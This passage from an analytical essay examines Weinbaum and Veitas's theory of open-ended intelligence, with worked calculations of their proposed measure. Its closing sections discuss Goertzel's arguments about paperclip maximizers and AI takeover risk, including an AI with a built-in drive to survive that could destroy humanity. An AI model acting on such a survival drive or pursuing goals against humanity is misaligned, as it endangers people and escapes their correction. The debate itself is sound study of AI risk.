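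In these models, what an agent does and what it believes about others depend on each other, much as Weinbaum and Veitas wanted. But all of them give the agent something to maximise. Orseau and Ring use a utility function. Leike and colleagues use rewards, as do Meulemans and colleagues. The latter list how an agent could safely change its own goals as an unsolved problem, and even then they want the new version of the agent to stay aligned with the old one's goals.

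The boundary between agent and environment also remains in a weaker form. One rule generates the whole history of a universe, but that history still alternates between symbols labelled as the agent's actions and symbols labelled as its observations and rewards. Somebody has to attach those labels before the agent can predict itself.

Mutual prediction also depends on all the agents consulting the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agents a "precomputed consistency", and would like to do without it. Weinbaum and Veitas want a theory of intelligence to explain how two strangers with no common language, and no such consistency, come to understand each other.

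## Open-ended intelligence, the proposed alternative

Weinbaum and Veitas use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the process by which something becomes intelligent. To show how understanding can begin without a common code, they give the example of two people who share no language. One may not know whether the other's strong hug is friendly or a covert threat. The two can only find out what such signals mean by continuing to exchange them.

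Weinbaum and Veitas want to explain how agents arise, so they can't assume an agent from the outset. They start with sense-making, the process that brings about distinctions, objects and relations. They accept the odd consequence that at first there is "no one for whom sense is being made".

### An argument between two people

Weinbaum and Veitas draw mainly on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. On the older view, which they trace to Aristotle, the world consists of individual things with stable properties. Simondon was more interested in individuation, the process by which a thing comes to be distinct from its surroundings. He saw the individual as a temporarily stable phase of that process, still able to change in ways nobody yet knows.

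Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate individuation with the example of two people arguing about something they have to do together. The argument continues because each wants to keep their own opinion and change the other's. If they settle a point, the tension eases and they have a shared position to build on. If they discover that they disagree more deeply than they thought, the argument may turn into a fight. The positions they share give the pair an identity of its own, but some disagreements usually remain, and these can start another argument or undo what they had already settled.

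Each step affects what can happen next, because what the two have already agreed limits what they can usefully say, and each exchange changes that agreement. Simondon calls this process transduction. Weinbaum and Veitas compare it to a computer program that rewrites its own code as it runs.

They distinguish this from self-organization as scientists usually describe it, in which a system settles into one of the states already available to it, like a marble coming to rest in a bowl. In individuation, the bowl can change shape too. They conclude that nobody can deduce the outcome from general principles or infer it from similar cases, because every such conflict is unique.

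That claim is too strong. A couple's friends can often tell how an argument will end because they have heard it before. A program that rewrites itself still follows the fixed rules of the computer it runs on. The comparison suggests that fixed rules can produce much novelty, which makes it less clear that individuation needs anything more.

### How a boundary forms

To describe the process more generally, Weinbaum and Veitas imagine a large and varied population of elements that affect one another. They call these elements agents, but in a much looser sense than Legg and Hutter do. Agents could be neurons, people or companies, and they don't need goals. An element counts as an agent if what happens to it can change how it affects others.

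Even if elements interact haphazardly, some will happen to affect each other more than they affect the rest. A cluster that forms by chance like this could soon disappear, so Weinbaum and Veitas add a rule that the more strongly a cluster's members already affect each other, the more often they will interact in future. Similarly, connections in the brain strengthen between neurons that fire together.

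Another of their examples is a group whose members speak different languages. People soon give up on conversations they can't follow and spend more time with those they understand, so smaller groups form by language without anyone planning them. People can also adjust their behaviour, for instance by learning a few of each other's words. Weinbaum and Veitas think a lasting pattern requires influence in both directions, even if one direction is indirect. If A changes B but B never affects A, A can't adjust to B.

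At some point a group of activities may begin to sustain itself, with each activity depending on others in the group that in turn depend on it. In a living cell, for example, the membrane holds together the chemicals whose reactions produce the membrane. The technical term for this property is operational closure, and people would normally call a group that has it an individual.

Weinbaum and Veitas think most individuals keep changing even then. A football club may replace a few players every season and have none of the original team after twenty years. Each season's team is much like the previous one, but the last may play nothing like the first. Weinbaum and Veitas call this a fluid identity. They expect intelligence to grow most in groups of this kind, which are orderly enough to hold together but loose enough to form new patterns.

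The groups that form at one level can be the elements of the next, as cells make up organs and people make up organizations. Higher and lower levels affect each other. Social pressure can cause stress that affects a person's cells, and a cell that turns cancerous can leave the person unable to work. Weinbaum and Veitas see no limit in principle to the number of levels.

The model has its own presumptions. It starts with distinct elements that have their own properties, and with a tendency to repeat interactions. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that the elements formed in the same way at a lower level, and that the tendency to form habits is itself a result of individuation. But they also say that without this tendency there would be only disorder, so it is hard to see how individuation could have produced the tendency. In a footnote they suggest that the world may have a bias towards order, which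 is comparable to the preference for simplicity that Legg and Hutter's formula needs.

### Whether the process is intelligent

Weinbaum and Veitas argue that the process by which groups form is intelligent because it solves problems, even though nobody could have stated those problems beforehand. Wings, for example, solve the problem of flight, but we can identify that problem only by looking at animals that fly. Their most important example is evolution. They consider organisms "undeniably intelligent" and say that the process that produced them deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

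But if one infers the problem from a process's result, the process can't fail to solve it. By this standard, a river that carves a valley has solved the problem of getting its water to the sea by that route. Weinbaum and Veitas accept something close to this, since they credit rivers, stars, weather systems and even wars with a limited intelligence. They then narrow their interest to cognitive systems, but they understand cognition so broadly that its individuation shows open-ended intelligence "by definition". This will not persuade anyone who doubts that natural selection is intelligent.

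They still have some reason to call evolution intelligent. Evolution and an engineer can both produce a wing that works, and evolution has produced a far wider range of working designs than any engineer. If intelligence is whatever produces good solutions, it seems arbitrary to exclude evolution just because it had no plan. But this defence needs some standard for what counts as a good solution.

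### Where values come from

Weinbaum and Veitas think values emerge along with the individuals who hold them. They give the example of a market where several vendors sell the same thing. Suppose apples cost 2 euros a bag at one stall and 4 at another. As buyers hear about this, they go to the cheaper stall until the other one lowers its price. Nobody chose the resulting price, but everyone who trades there afterwards has to take it into account.

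In the same way, a body comes to keep its temperature within a certain range. Weinbaum and Veitas say that an identity is only a set of variables that stay within such ranges. Before the variables settle, there are only "proto-values", which may be incoherent or conflict with each other.

The market example shows how a common value can emerge from existing ones. It doesn't show how the first values emerged, because the buyers already want apples and the vendors already want money. Weinbaum and Veitas could say that these wants formed earlier, at the level of bodies and cells, but they don't work through a case where values emerge without any earlier ones.

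Weinbaum and Veitas depart here from enactivism, an approach to cognition that otherwise influenced them heavily. Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo also hold that living things generate their own values. But they start with a system that sustains itself, for which things are good or bad according to how they affect its survival. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to live. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this makes self-preservation a value given in advance. They think sense-making comes before any identity and may involve breaking up an existing one, much as scientists sometimes abandon a theory for a better one.

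Weinbaum and Veitas's theory is more general as a result, but it loses a useful standard for judging behavior. An enactivist can say that a starving bacterium that swims away from sugar is making a mistake, and they have no equally simple way to say so. This matters for the self-rewarding agent that Legg and Hutter compared to a human taking drugs. A drug habit also grows through interactions that reinforce each other and can become very stable, and this account of values gives no reason to call it a worse result than a child's growing love of the piano.

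### The proposed measure

A measure of open-ended intelligence might supply the missing standard. Weinbaum and Veitas sketch one based on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's work on integrated information. The first part is integration, the extent to which the states of the elements depend on each other:

I(P) = Σ H(p_i) − H(P)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The formula adds up the entropy of each element p_i and subtracts the entropy of the whole population P. If the elements are independent, the two amounts are equal and integration is zero.

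Integration alone would favour elements that all do the same thing, which Weinbaum and Veitas consider redundant. They therefore add a second part, operational complexity, written OC. To calculate it, one splits the population into a subset X of k elements and the remaining elements, and finds the mutual information (MI) between the two, which is the number of bits that observing one reveals about the other. One averages this over all subsets of size k, then adds up the averages for every k from 1 to half the population:

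OC(P) = Σ average MI(X, P − X)

The intelligence of the population at a given time is then Int = F(I, OC). Weinbaum and Veitas say that F should balance the two quantities, but they don't specify the function.

Four elements are enough to try this out. Each is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, so each has an entropy of one bit.

| Population | H(P) | I | Average MI, k = 1 | Average MI, k = 2 | OC |
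|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two independent pairs of copies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The 1.33 is an average over the six ways to choose two of the four elements, when A always matches B and C always matches D. Choosing A and B, or C and D, reveals nothing about the other two elements. Each of the other four choices takes one element from each pair and reveals the remaining two exactly, which is worth 2 bits. The average is therefore (4 × 2)/6, or about 1.33 bits.

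The first row contradicts the paper. Weinbaum and Veitas write that independent elements have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives them zero. Their verbal description of operational complexity, as the number of distinct behaviours a system can show, fits H(P) much better, since four independent elements have sixteen possible joint states and four identical ones have only two.

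One could change either the paper's words or its formula. The formula for OC already ranks the two pairs first and the independent elements last, so it does much of the balancing that F is meant to do. One could instead follow the words and measure complexity by H(P). Multiplying H(P) by I gives 0 for the independent elements, 3 for the identical ones and 4 for the pairs, which is the order the paper's description suggests. But multiplying OC by I gives 0, 6 and 4.67, which puts the identical elements first. The choice of F can therefore decide which population counts as more intelligent.

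Weinbaum and Veitas also suggest testing for boundaries by dividing the integration within a group by its mutual information with everything else. A result well above 1 is supposed to indicate a distinct cluster. With four identical elements, any two score 1 and any three score 2, although nothing sets the three apart from the fourth. Weinbaum and Veitas note that these simplified formulas ignore differences in group size.

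Even a corrected measure would not detect which elements affect which others. If one element took the value 0 or 1 at random and the other three copied it, they would score the same as any four identical elements, although the first never responds to the rest. Weinbaum and Veitas acknowledge this limitation and add that the statistics of signals can't capture what the signals mean to complicated elements such as people. A well-drilled gang could score as highly as a well-drilled orchestra, so the measure doesn't distinguish the drug habit from the piano either.

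### From theory to software

Weinbaum and Veitas grant that the goal-based approach measures success simply and reliably, and they aren't sure that anyone can quantify individuation in general. They also expect its products to be unpredictable and hard to put to use. People can now see what eyes, courts and money are for, but could hardly have seen it while these were taking shape. They suggest looking for ways to guide the process or combine it with goal-directed systems, and list a computer simulation as future work.

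Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), took a step in that direction. He designed software that combines two existing techniques: the actor model, in which many independent programs communicate by sending messages, and graph computing, which stores data as a network of nodes and links that programs can explore. The programs coordinate through stigmergy, meaning each responds to changes that others have made in a shared environment, as ants follow trails left by other ants.

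Veitas tried the design in simulations of a decentralized exchange called OfferNets. The software searches for cycles of trades, such as one where Ann has what Ben wants, Ben has what Carl wants, and Carl has what Ann wants. He compared centralized and decentralized search, and examined how the search depended on the network's size and structure.

These simulations tested a method of decentralized computing, not the theory itself, because they started with a set task: finding cycles of trades. To test open-ended intelligence, researchers would have to start with elements that had no such task and see whether agents with their own goals emerged. They would also need a way to recognize failure. Veitas describes his own inquiry as a process "without a clear success criterion", which is reasonable for exploratory design but makes it hard to know what result would count against the theory.

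### Goertzel and the paperclips

Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, applied open-ended intelligence to the question of whether AI might endanger people, which Weinbaum and Veitas's paper does not discuss. He was answering Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fear that a very capable AI could pursue a goal disastrous for humanity. Their best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns the whole universe into paperclips because that is its only goal. Goertzel replied that this is a danger of building systems to maximize rewards, and that if intelligence is open-ended, the dangers "no longer appear to loom so large".

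He also disputed the importance of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Goertzel wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao's writings, and nobody worries about that. He argued that engineers will build and teach real AI systems, so these won't be a random selection from all possible minds. This is a fair objection to treating a possibility as a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

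In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence as a system that pursues both individuation and self-transcendence, meaning it tries to survive as an individual and also to grow into something it can't yet understand. These aims conflict, so he proposes to reason about them with paraconsistent logic, which tolerates contradictions. A person who is really growing could then say that "future me is the same as past me" is both true and false. Goertzel concludes that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy the intelligence itself.

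This differs from Weinbaum's theory in two relevant ways. Goertzel uses "individuation" mainly for an existing individual's survival, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas use it for the process by which individuals form, and they refuse to make self-preservation a starting point. The case against paperclips depends on a drive to survive that Goertzel added. Goertzel also makes individuation and self-transcendence the system's core goal, whereas Weinbaum's thesis abstract calls open-ended intelligence "neither purposeful or predictive but rather experimental and productive".

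Even Goertzel's version of the argument gives people little reason to feel safe. He grants that a paperclip maximizer may be possible, but says it would be better to regard it as a "rogue physical process", like an atom bomb, than as a general intelligence. Changing the label would not make it less dangerous. Goertzel also says that most researchers building agents that learn from experience are working on reward maximization, so by his account they are trying to build the dangerous kind of system.

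An AI that did want to survive and grow could still destroy humanity without destroying itself. Goertzel would like such systems to help all others survive and grow too. He suggests that if the universe tends in that direction, the tendency might act as an "immune system" against paperclip maximizers, but he gives no evidence of such a tendency.

Weinbaum's recent comments are more about what AI should be like than how dangerous it is. According to The Trajectory's *Weaver Weinbaum* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, he thinks intelligence should expand the space of possible goals and values instead of only optimizing for predefined ones. This is an ideal for designers, and it doesn't settle what happens if they fail to achieve it.

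Goertzel debated the danger with the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that the orthogonality thesis might be true in principle but was irrelevant in practice. He was most worried about the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when people would try to use AI for their own ends. He had a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, but he had not convinced himself that a nasty one would improve. He therefore wants developers to make compassion one of an AI's top-level goals from the beginning, which means giving it a goal in advance.
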